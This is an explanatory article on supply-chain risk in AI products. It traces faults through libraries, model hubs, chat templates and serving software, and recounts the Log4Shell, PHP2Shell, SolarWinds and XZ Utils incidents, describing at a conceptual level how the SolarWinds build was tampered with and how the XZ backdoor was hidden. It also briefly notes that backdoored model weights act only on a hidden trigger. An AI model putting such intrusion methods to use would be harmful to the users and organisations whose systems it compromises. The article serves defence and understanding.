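# Software supply-chain risk in AI systems: how faults in upstream components reach finished products

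## How an AI product is assembled and how a fault travels through it

A software supply chain is the collection of components, tools and services behind a finished program. The phrase comes from manufacturing, where a car maker might buy its brakes from one firm and its windscreens from another. A company that sells an AI product writes a small part of it and takes the rest from outsiders: code libraries, compilers, pretrained models, datasets, and the services that build and deliver them. A component is any part that somebody makes separately from the product. "Upstream" refers to where a component is made, and "downstream" to everything that uses it.

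Faults travel downstream with the components that contain them. A mistake by one volunteer, or code that an intruder slips into the volunteer's project, can reach thousands of products whose makers have never heard of the volunteer. AI products inherit this problem because they are mostly ordinary software, to which they add models and data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) therefore includes in the supply chain all the software that produces, transforms, stores or serves an AI system's files, from the first collection of training data to the answer on a user's screen.

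A customer-service chatbot for an online shop is a useful example. Customers ask it where a parcel is or whether they can return a pair of shoes.

### Application code and libraries

The shop's own developers write the application code, which is often short. It takes the customer's message, fetches the order and the relevant page of the returns policy, combines them with instructions into one text, sends that text to a language model, and checks the answer before the customer sees it. Nearly every step relies on a library, which is ready-made code for a common job such as querying a database or handling web requests. A component that a piece of software needs is called a dependency. The ones the application names are direct dependencies. Libraries have dependencies of their own, which can have further dependencies. The application needs these too, and they are called transitive dependencies.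 The shop's developers may never learn their names.

Developers get libraries from a package registry, a public service from which tools install software packages by name. PyPI serves Python and npm serves JavaScript. A Python developer types "pip install" and the name of a package. pip's documentation page *Dependency Resolution* describes the next step as a search, because pip does not start with a full list of the packages it will need. It picks the newest version of the requested package, reads which other packages that version depends on, picks the newest version of each, and repeats until nothing is missing. If two choices are incompatible, pip goes back and tries an older version of one of them, sometimes downloading many versions of a single package before it finds a combination that works.

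A developer who types one package name may receive dozens of packages. Running the same command a month later may install different code, because someone upstream has published a new version. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the exact version and hash of every dependency. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so the installer can reject any file that differs from the one the developers tested. But a lockfile also keeps a faulty version in place after the package's maintainers have fixed the fault.

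### The model, its tokenizer and its prompt template

A pretrained language model generates the chatbot's sentences. The model is a set of files containing mostly weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers download these files by name from a model hub, usually Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

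A model, like a software package, can change between downloads if its owner updates the files under the same name. Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* explains that the download tool fetches the latest version from the model's main branch by default and keeps a copy on the local disk. To get the same files every time, a developer has to request a particular revision, most strictly by giving the full hash of one recorded state of the model's files.

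The model in an AI product is often derived from another model. Developers fine-tune existing models, which means training them further for a new purpose, and others may fine-tune the results again. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and traced the ancestry of the 2,975 models that these applications used directly. Of these models, 42.8% descended from another model. The longest line of descent ran to 40 generations, though most ended after two or fewer.

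A model's weights come with two small components: a tokenizer and, for chat models, a prompt template. Language models operate on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. A customer sees a conversation between two speakers, but the model only continues one long sequence of tokens, so the template inserts control tokens to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models fine-tuned from the same base model that use different control tokens, and warns of drastically worse performance with the wrong ones. If the control token that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the customer's question instead of answering it.

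### Serving software, container image and cloud service

Serving software loads the weights, runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs) and returns its answers to users. vLLM is a common open-source example. Serving software can also change the answers. It translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the way it does so can alter numerical results even when the weights stay the same. Operators also often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory and time. The quantized model usually keeps the original name, though its behavior may differ slightly.

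The developers then pack the application code, the libraries and the necessary system software into a container image, a bundle that a computer can start as one unit. An image is an artifact, the file that somebody delivers and runs, as distinct from the source code. Developers produce it with a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test the source code, turn it into artifacts and publish them. Most developers start from a base image, such as one that the chip maker Nvidia publishes with its GPU software included. A patch to that base image changes the environment of every training job and product that inherits from it. Because an image may stack several others and draw packages from several registries, no single file lists everything in it. A bill of materials is meant to provide that list of a product's components in machine-readable form.

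Finally, the shop rents computers from a cloud service, which runs the image and carries customers' messages to it. A setting can matter as much as a file here too, because one routing rule can send customers to a different version of the model. Many shops never download weights and instead pay a provider to run the model. That shortens the shop's own list of components but not the supply chain, because the provider has its own libraries, compilers and images. The shop also loses the ability to roll back the model when the provider replaces it, though it can still roll back its own code.

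### How much software this is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured a stack of this sort. They listed the roles an AI system has to fill, such as vector store (a database for searching documents by meaning), training orchestrator or model registry, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each role. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and they selected one released version of each. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every role. They then traced the projects' dependencies using each programming language's own package manager.

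The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the transitive packages another 309 million, about 392 million in all. Someone who chooses one of these projects therefore takes on, on average, nearly four lines of code they did not select for each line in the project. The general-purpose layer beneath the AI software, which includes container tools, build systems and monitoring, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines.

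These totals describe a plausible stack, and a different selection of 48 projects would give different totals. No single organization runs the whole stack, because it includes software for collecting data and training models, which the maker of a chatbot's model uses but the chatbot's owner may never use. In other respects the count is too low. Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for components in C and C++, the languages of much high-speed numerical code. They also left out GPU drivers and calls to the operating system, which package managers do not list, as well as generated code and copies of other projects' code. The line count does not show how many lines run in a given product or how many are faulty.

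In the applications that Ma and colleagues gathered, chains of library dependencies were most often seven links long, and the longest had fifteen. Of the applications, 49% depended on at least one library with a publicly known vulnerability, and about 70% of those applications could have reduced the risk by updating to repaired versions. The sample leans toward small public demonstrations, most of which attracted few users, so a bank's chatbot may be less exposed. A vulnerable library also does no harm to an application that never uses the affected function.

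### Kinds of fault and points of entry

Reliability engineers distinguish a fault from its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a service deviates from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. Many errors never lead to a failure. If a chatbot uses a library that rounds refunds wrongly, the incorrect line of code is the fault, the wrong amount in the chatbot's memory is the error, and the failure occurs when the chatbot shows a customer that amount.

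Faults in components come in three kinds. An accidental defect is a mistake that does harm without an attacker, like the rounding of refunds. An exploitable vulnerability is usually an honest mistake too, but it is a weakness that does harm only when an attacker uses it. OSV's *GHSA 69j4 grxj j64p* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes one in vLLM. An option in users' requests could make the server convert text into tokens at a point where that work held up everything else, so any user with an account could stall the server for all the others by sending a long enough text. A malicious insertion is code, data or a change to a model that somebody put there to do harm.

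The distinction between a known vulnerability and a malicious insertion matters most when the shop has to respond. Installing the newest version quickly is usually the best defense against a known vulnerability. After a malicious insertion, the newest version may be the dangerous one, and the shops that had put off updating are safe. A lockfile, which keeps dependencies at fixed versions, therefore helps against a malicious insertion but delays the fix for a known vulnerability.

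A fault of any kind can enter at three points. It may be in the component's source code, where a reader could in principle find it. It may enter during the build, so that clean source code produces a faulty artifact. This can happen without malice, as when a compiler bug turns a correct program into an incorrect one. Or it may enter during delivery, when the source and build are sound but the user receives a different file because an attacker has taken over a name on a registry or stolen a credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular person or program).

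Build pipelines are attractive targets because they hold many credentials. A single pipeline may publish packages, export models and update the running product. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which build pipeline made an artifact and from which source. It makes it possible to detect a substitute built elsewhere, but an intruder inside the legitimate pipeline also gets a valid signature.

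### Why a fault can lie dormant

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. A component with a dormant fault can pass every test its makers run, and the fault can then become active when something changes downstream, even if no one upstream makes a new mistake.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* records a case in detail. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is good at tool calls, structured requests by which a model asks the surrounding software to do something, such as look up an order. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. An engineer ran a downloaded copy of the model on vLLM and got 218.

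Most of the loss came from a single missing argument. Kimi's template code added the marker that opens the assistant's turn only if it received this argument, which it accepted through a catch-all for extra arguments instead of declaring it by name. vLLM's developers had chosen, for security reasons, to pass on only declared arguments, so vLLM dropped this one without an error message, and the model received conversations that ended after the user's message.

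The engineer found two smaller mismatches. In one, vLLM converted empty messages from plain text into a list, and the template, written for plain text, copied the list's punctuation into the prompt. In the other, when earlier messages in a conversation contained tool-call labels in an unofficial format, the model sometimes used that format too, and vLLM discarded the call because its parser accepted only the official format. This never happened on Moonshot's service because it rewrote old labels before passing them to the model.

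Fixing the template raised the number of valid calls to roughly a thousand. More than 300 malformed calls remained, partly because vLLM did not at the time restrict the model to the tools offered in each request, as Moonshot's service does. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the later Kimi K3 replaces the usual text template with a program that writes the exact control tokens.

Neither component is clearly the faulty one here. The catch-all in the template was harmless on Moonshot's service, and vLLM's restriction was a sensible precaution. A test of either part alone could have passed. The fault became active when a user combined them, and from outside it looked as if the model was bad at using tools.

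### Many packages, shared by many products

A short calculation shows what 11,508 packages can mean for the odds. Suppose that each package has a 0.01% chance of containing a serious fault, and that the packages are independent, so that a fault in one makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. Each package is then sound with probability 0.9999. The probability that all of them are sound is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 11,508 times, about 0.32, which leaves

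1 − (0.9999)^11508 ≈ 0.68

as the chance of at least one serious fault, or 68%. The 0.01% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With 0.001% the answer falls to 11%; with 0.1% a fault is all but certain. Whatever the true rate, a risk that anyone would ignore in one package can become considerable across thousands.

Independence is a poor assumption too. Within one product, a single maintainer or build service may be responsible for many packages, so faults arrive in clusters. For the same average fault rate, clustering makes it more likely that a product has no faults, but a product that has any will tend to have more of them. Dependence between products is a larger problem. If two companies use exactly the same 11,508 packages, whenever one has a serious fault, so does the other. The probability that both have one is therefore 68%, compared with about 47% (0.68 × 0.68) if their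 faults were independent.

Real AI products share many components. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages for work with language models on PyPI and npm. About 99.3% of them had fewer than five other packages depending on them directly, but 1,891 packages depended directly on openai, 1,864 on pandas, which handles tables of data, and 1,043 on transformers, which loads and runs models. In this network, a critical vulnerability reached an average of 8.3 packages at the first step downstream and 142.1 at the second. The median at the second step was only 5, so a few heavily used packages produce the high average, and most vulnerabilities spread to few packages.

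Models are at least as concentrated. Starting from a sample of models, Ma and colleagues followed declared fine-tuning links in both directions and found 109,211 models, of which 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to 161 root models. The method favors large families, because following these links finds related models, and it relies on what uploaders chose to declare. Descent alone does not prove that a model has inherited a particular fault, but a fault in a popular root model leaves a very large number of models to check. Sharing components also has an advantage, since one repair to pandas serves everyone who installs it. A repair to a root model does not reach its descendants in the same way, because each has its own weights.

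### Code and weights

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the files in an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Source code, templates and configuration files are symbolic. They specify behavior through explicit logic, and a competent reader can work out from the text what a program will do. In practice nobody reads everything, since 392 million lines would take one person almost two hundred working years at an assumed thousand lines an hour. But someone who suspects a particular function can read it and compare it line by line with the previous version.

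Model weights contain no such text, only long arrays of numbers. The model's behavior depends on all of these numbers together, and is shaped by the training data and by chance events during training. An engineer cannot tell from inspecting the numbers alone whether the model will state a refund policy correctly, or give a false one when the input contains a certain phrase. Two versions of a model may differ in nearly every number and still behave almost the same way.

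A second safeguard for ordinary software also fails here. Some projects have reproducible builds, which means that anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then rebuild the program and compare hashes to detect tampering. Repeating a training run does not produce an identical file. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the last digits. That order varies from run to run, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. Two runs of the same procedure therefore end in different weights even without tampering, so a mismatch between their hashes is not evidence of it. The hash of a model file still confirms that the download matches what the publisher released, but not how the publisher, or an intruder on the publisher's machines, produced the file.

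Some steps around training, such as preparing the data or converting a finished model to another format, can be repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking those steps by hash, so that only the training has to be taken on trust. The shop has to rely on testing to check how the weights behave. Tests can catch an accidental defect that shows up in answers to common questions. They are much less likely to catch a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

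## Log4Shell, 2021: one flaw nested inside thousands of products

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of events such as sign-ins and failed payments. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In December 2021, a vulnerability in Log4j became public. The flaw, nicknamed Log4Shell, let an outsider take control of a computer by getting it to log one line of text.

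Log entries often include text that outsiders typed, such as the search term in a failed search. Log4j also had a feature called lookups, which let a programmer put a specially marked expression in a log message for Log4j to replace with a value such as the date. In July 2013 a contributor offered a new kind of lookup based on JNDI (Java Naming and Directory Interface), which Java programs use to request data and objects by name from a directory server, and the project team accepted it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel on major cyber incidents, traces the vulnerability to this addition.

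Log4j searched the whole log message for expressions, including the part an outsider had typed. An expression could name any directory server, including one the outsider ran, and the program would then execute Java code that the server returned.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot looks up shoes through a search server, a finished product written in Java. An attacker types a lookup expression instead of a shoe's name, and the chatbot passes it on. The search server logs the failed search with Log4j, which contacts the attacker's machine and runs the code it sends back. The shop's developers write Python and may never have heard of Log4j. The makers of the search server may not have either, if Log4j was included as a dependency of another library.

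### Disclosure and response

An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to Apache on November 24, 2021. Apache's volunteers work in the open, so anyone could read the proposed fix from November 29, eleven days before the official release. On December 9 a Chinese security company posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack, and Apache rushed out version 2.15.0 the next day. Five days after the disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was detecting 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw. Researchers examining Log4j found more flaws, and Apache had issued three further releases by December 28, so the teams that had updated fastest had to update again.

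The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review in 2013 by someone who understood the security side of JNDI could have caught the mistake, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would have missed it.

One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, about what sixteen people work in a year. Apache does not know who uses its software, and nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j. Software bills of materials are meant to provide that information. Teams that could not update at once had other ways to stop the attack. Some blocked outgoing connections so that Log4j could not reach the attacker's server, and others deleted the one file that performed JNDI lookups.

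### Five levels down

A count by Google's Open Source Insights team found that, as of December 16, 35,863 packages on Maven Central, the main Java registry, had at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code (Google, 2021). That was more than 8% of the registry, while the median vulnerability there affects less than 0.1%. Only about 7,000 of the packages depended on Log4j directly. The other 80% depended on it transitively, through other packages, most often five levels down and sometimes nine. Google later cut the total to just over 17,000, about 4%, after a correction to the official description of the flaw. The depth figures come from the earlier, wider count.

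Depth slows repairs because each Java package, by convention, specifies one exact version of each dependency. Suppose the shop's search server uses a reporting library, which uses a database connector, which uses a connection pool, which uses a configuration reader, which uses Log4j. When Apache releases a repaired Log4j, the search server keeps using the old version because the configuration reader still specifies it. The configuration reader's maintainers have to change the version number, test the result and publish a release. The connection pool still specifies the old configuration reader, so its maintainers have to do the same, followed by those of the connector and then the reporting library. Only then can the makers of the search server build an update, which the shop still has to install.

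These steps must happen in order, because the pool cannot depend on a release of the reader that does not yet exist. If each of the four projects in between takes a week, the makers of the search server start work in the fifth week. Some maintainers have also abandoned their projects and will never publish a release. If each project independently has a 90% chance of ever issuing its release, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so about a third of such chains never deliver the repair.

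The makers of the search server can take a shortcut by requesting the repaired Log4j themselves, because Java's tools use the version requested nearest to the product and override those requested further down. But they first have to know that Log4j is there, and one of the four libraries may fail with a version its maintainers never tested. The shop cannot take this shortcut if it has only the finished program.

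JavaScript developers more often accept a range of versions for each dependency, so the next build can include a fix. It can also include a faulty or malicious release, so some teams wait a few days before installing new versions.

In less than a week, maintainers had repaired 4,620 of the affected Java packages, or 13%, which Google considered a huge effort. Across all earlier critical vulnerabilities on Maven Central, maintainers had repaired fewer than half of the affected packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

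### Present or reachable?

Most security scanners compare the names and versions of a product's components with a list of known vulnerabilities and flag every match. Critics object that a match shows only that a vulnerable component is present, and that the flaw can do harm only if the product runs the faulty code on input an attacker can influence. Ma and colleagues measured presence when they found a vulnerable library in 49% of AI applications.

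Log4j has two main parts, log4j-api and log4j-core. The first official description of the flaw named both, so Google counted packages that depended on either. Only log4j-core turned out to have the flaw, and roughly half of the packages dropped off the list when Google corrected its count. Scanners that read only version numbers would also keep reporting the danger after a team had removed it by deleting the JNDI file.

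Reachability analysis tries to improve on this by checking whether outside input can reach the faulty function. A tool maps which functions in a program call which others, then follows the calls from the points where that input enters. If no path leads to the faulty function, the team can put the update off. The map may include paths that no real input takes, and it can miss calls that a program puts together only while running. Log4Shell was hard for this method to catch because the JNDI lookup was a plug-in that the text of a message could trigger. An analysis of the search server's own code would show only an ordinary request to write a log entry. Many versions had the feature switched on by default, so almost any program that used them to log outsiders' text was exposed, and the crude scanners were more accurate in this case.

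The critics have a better case with other flaws. In late 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, rebuilt their Windows packages because of a flaw in Brotli, a compression library included in them. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), a program reaches the faulty code through PHP's cURL extension, which fetches web pages, and only if automatic decompression is on. cURL leaves it off by default, but an application or one of its libraries may turn it on. Two products with identical copies of Brotli can therefore face different risks, and a scanner that checks only the version cannot detect the difference.

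A supplier can report whether a vulnerability affects its product in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice that gives the product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. For "not affected", the supplier gives a reason, such as that the product does not include the faulty code, never executes it, or gives an attacker no control over its input. The makers of the search server can then do the analysis once, so that thousands of shops don't have to repeat it. But the shops have to trust a supplier that has an interest in reporting "not affected", and the statement holds only for the version and settings the supplier examined.

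It also holds only for the attacks that people know about.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

PHP runs about 71% of websites. In 2024, while fixing problems found by an outside audit, one of its core developers noticed that PHP could mishandle memory when a request ran out of it. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese account, reports that the developers could not agree on a solution and turned to more clearly defined problems.

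On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported that an outsider could use the same weakness to run code on a server. OpenAI independently identified the cause the same day. Calif's researchers had worked with AI models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026). Another security company, Wiz, then built attacks on standard website software and said that one researcher with AI had done in a week what would once have taken a team of specialists months. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* noted, however, that a human at Calif had decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004.

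In *php2shell*, the web host OVHcloud explains the two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. When a request exceeds its memory limit, PHP abandons it, cleans up and moves on to the next. If this happens while PHP is still preparing the request, the cleanup treats half-finished data as complete. It also leaves things behind that the next request may use. According to the PHP project, an attack on the most exposed setup can succeed before any of the website's own code runs. A website's owner therefore could not dismiss the warning by showing that the site never called a particular function.

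PHP's developers had 71 days between Calif's report and the release of the repair, and gave Linux distributors the patches in advance. The secret held until almost the end. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, by a company that filters web traffic, gives the final hours in Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, without technical details |
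| 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
| about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 07:41 | The software company Chainguard releases repaired images early, which lets attackers compare old and new files |
| 14:00 | Scheduled release of the repair |

By 14:00 more than a hundred internet addresses had used such tools. A tool's name does not prove that it works, and about a third of the traffic Fastly stored through midday on October 22 was labeled defensive by its senders. More worryingly, Amazon found an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers from October 17, four days before the release. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon could not explain how the attacker knew.

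Defenders had no time between disclosure and the first attempted attacks, and about two days before the first known break-ins. The security company Dream traced a campaign from October 23 that breached 25 servers and concentrated on Palo Alto Networks firewalls, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). PHP was built into those firewalls, as Log4j had been built into many products, so their owners had acquired it by buying a security device.

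Patching took much longer than two days. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), published nearly a week after the release, gave figures from the internet-scanning company Censys: 11.2 million PHP services reported a repaired version, 32.5 million reported a vulnerable one, and over 60 million did not report a version. Some of the 32.5 million were probably safe, since Linux distributors often repair an old version without changing its number. Still, updates had surged for two days and then fallen sharply. Nearly 73% of installations ran unsupported versions of PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Hosting companies could make repairs on their customers' behalf. OVHcloud wrote its own for eight old versions that had no official one, and site owners on its shared hosting had to do nothing.

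Three weeks after the release, the mass break-ins that many experts expected had not happened. ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes. PHP2Shell is much harder to exploit than Log4Shell, partly because modern systems place code at random positions in memory. A researcher told TechRadar that many of the attack programs in circulation were written by AI and that most did not work reliably on real systems. So in this case AI did more to speed up the discovery of the flaws than to help ordinary criminals use them. That may be temporary. By late October, the security firm Trail of Bits had built an unpublished attack that its chief executive said worked against standard configurations, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

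Finding flaws this quickly burdens the people upstream. @IT reports that PHP's security team had published 15 vulnerabilities since July and dealt with more than a hundred other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The foundation that supports the language has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. On November 19 it released patches for 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a security firm had used AI models to find one of the critical flaws.

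## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: clean source code, altered product

Log4Shell sat in Log4j's public source code for eight years, where a specialist could have found it. In two other well-known cases, attackers altered the product on its way from the source code to the user, so someone who read all the source would have found no working attack. The first product was Orion, network-monitoring software that the Texas company SolarWinds sells to large organizations. The second was XZ Utils, a free compression library that a volunteer maintained.

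### SolarWinds: a file swapped during compilation

Compilation turns source code into a program that a computer can run. SolarWinds compiled Orion on a build server. Intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian, installed a program on that server that investigators named SUNSPOT.

*SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains how malware of the same name inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether Microsoft's build tool was compiling Orion. If so, it saved a copy of one source file and put a version containing the backdoor in its place. When the build tool finished, SUNSPOT restored the original. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen only SolarWinds' own code.

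The intruders took precautions against a failed build, which would have made the developers investigate. SUNSPOT compared the file's hash with an expected value and left the file alone if the developers had changed it. The intruders also switched off compiler warnings around their own code. They had tested the method in October 2019, months before using it.

Customers could check Orion's digital signature, a code that a publisher computes from a file with a private key, to confirm who signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. But SolarWinds signed Orion after compiling it, so the signature covered the backdoor too. SANS's *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* concluded that the attackers had probably not compromised the signing certificate. They did not need to, because SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored software and delivered it from its own servers.

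The altered updates came out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds notified about 33,000 customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 had an affected version, according to *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* (Paganini, 2020). SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) puts the number of customers who suffered a break-in at under 100. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access. After up to two weeks of inactivity, the backdoor looked up an internet address that contained the customer's network name in coded form, which let the attackers pick targets among the remaining customers. Its later messages resembled Orion's normal traffic, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020).

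Nobody recognized the backdoor for almost nine months. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since at least January 2019. SC Media reported that two customers had contacted the company's support staff about problems that, in hindsight, appeared related to the attack.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own systems. The *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021) describes the search. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. The employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff investigated, and after exhausting nearly every other lead, they examined a server that ran Orion. They decompiled the software, translating the finished program back into code a person can read, and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds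 on December 12. Most other victims learned of the attack only when the authorities or a business partner told them.

### XZ Utils: a release archive that differed from the repository

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how he came to share control with the attacker, a person or group using the name Jia Tan. In October 2021, Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch, and useful ones followed. From April 2022, two other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over. He replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do. The accounts' email addresses appear almost nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

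By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. That month, Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google service that tests open-source software to receive its bug reports on XZ. The backdoor appeared in February 2024, more than two years after Jia Tan's first patch.

Collin and Jia Tan kept the source code in a public Git repository, which records every change. For each version they also published a release archive, a compressed bundle of the source and some additional files, such as manual pages and build scripts, that users would otherwise have to generate. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora compile thousands of projects into an operating system, and many of them built XZ from the release archive.

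Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. Most of it was in the repository, hidden in two compressed test files. Such files are normal in a compression library, which has to cope with damaged input, and a reviewer cannot read them as text. The lines that extracted the hidden code and added it to the library were only in the release archive, in an altered build script. Collin points out in *xz backdoor* that the test files are harmless without those lines. Release archives often contain scripts that are missing from the repository, so an extra one did not look suspicious.

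The attack's target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the software that starts a computer's services. The modification adds a systemd library that depended on XZ, which made XZ a transitive dependency of OpenSSH on those systems. The backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys, and anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands without logging in. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so the attack could not reach their OpenSSH servers by this route.

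The altered version reached Debian's development versions, a test version of Fedora, and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which updates continuously. Within weeks it would probably have been in the releases that run on most servers, perhaps including the one that the online shop rents for its chatbot.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ backdoor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he writes that logins on his Debian systems had been using a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors had reported errors in XZ's library. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version and 0.299 seconds without it. The backdoor spent most of the extra half second searching tables of function names in memory, which it did each time OpenSSH started. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the problem upstream.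 He published his findings on March 29, 2024, five weeks after the first altered release. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that he had apparently found the backdoor before anyone used it.

### What the usual checks would have shown

| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source repository | Clean code | Odd test files, but not the lines that activated them |
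| Checking the signature | Valid, from SolarWinds | Valid, from Jia Tan, an authorized maintainer |
| Comparing the download's hash with the published one | A match | A match |
| Comparing the release archive with the repository | Not possible for customers, who received only the compiled program | An altered script among many harmless differences |
| Compiling the repository's source on a separate machine | A different program | A different program, if the official build had activated the backdoor |

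A careful reviewer of XZ might have asked why no test used the new files, an omission Freund noticed afterwards. The signatures were valid, but a signature identifies the signer and does not certify the contents. Malicious AI packages also carried valid signatures in 2026.

Hashes failed for a similar reason. NixOS's build instructions for XZ included the expected hash of the release archive, but NixOS still distributed the altered version because the hash matched the altered file that Jia Tan had published. A bill of materials would have listed XZ by its correct name and version. Just Security's *Software backdoor is a wakeup call for cybersecurity* says a bill of materials alone probably would not have detected the backdoor, though it would have helped people find affected systems afterwards.

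An attack like the one on XZ is hard to catch by comparing the release archive with the repository, because honest archives differ from their repositories too, often in many files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) calls auditing those files hard and boring work, and says the time would be better spent on the source code. The database project PostgreSQL has made its release archives reproducible, so anyone can regenerate an archive from the repository and check that it is identical to the published one.

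### Reproducible builds

The last check in the table works only with reproducible builds, where separate parties who compile the same source get identical files. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. For example, the compiler may write the current time or the name of its working folder into the file. Developers can remove such differences, for example by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time.

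Comparing builds exposes tampering only if the parties producing them are independent. If SolarWinds had compiled Orion twice on the same server, the SUNSPOT malware could have swapped the source file both times, and the results might have matched. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. Customers still have to trust the company to do this because they do not have the source code.

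XZ was already reproducible, so repeating a distribution's build from the altered release archive, even on a different machine, would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building XZ twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository. If the archive contains only harmless additions, both builds should give the same program.

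NixOS could not replace its first build of XZ with one from the repository, because that requires autoconf, and NixOS needs XZ to build autoconf. Malka's second build therefore takes place later, when both tools exist. Even then, two ordinary NixOS builds might both have come out clean, because Freund found that the malicious script acted only during builds of Debian or RPM packages (RPM is Fedora's format). The comparison would have been most useful in the distributions that Jia Tan was targeting.

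In May 2026, Levsen's *Reproducing Debian in the real world* reported that a public service had reproduced 97.2% of packages for common PC processors in Debian's next release, and 95.6% in the current one. The service rebuilds the packages that Debian distributes, using Debian's records of the original build environment. That month Debian also stopped accepting new packages into its testing version if nobody can reproduce them, and updates if they make a reproducible package unreproducible. OSnews' *Debian embraces reproducible builds* quotes the release team's decision that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Older packages that cannot be reproduced may stay for now.

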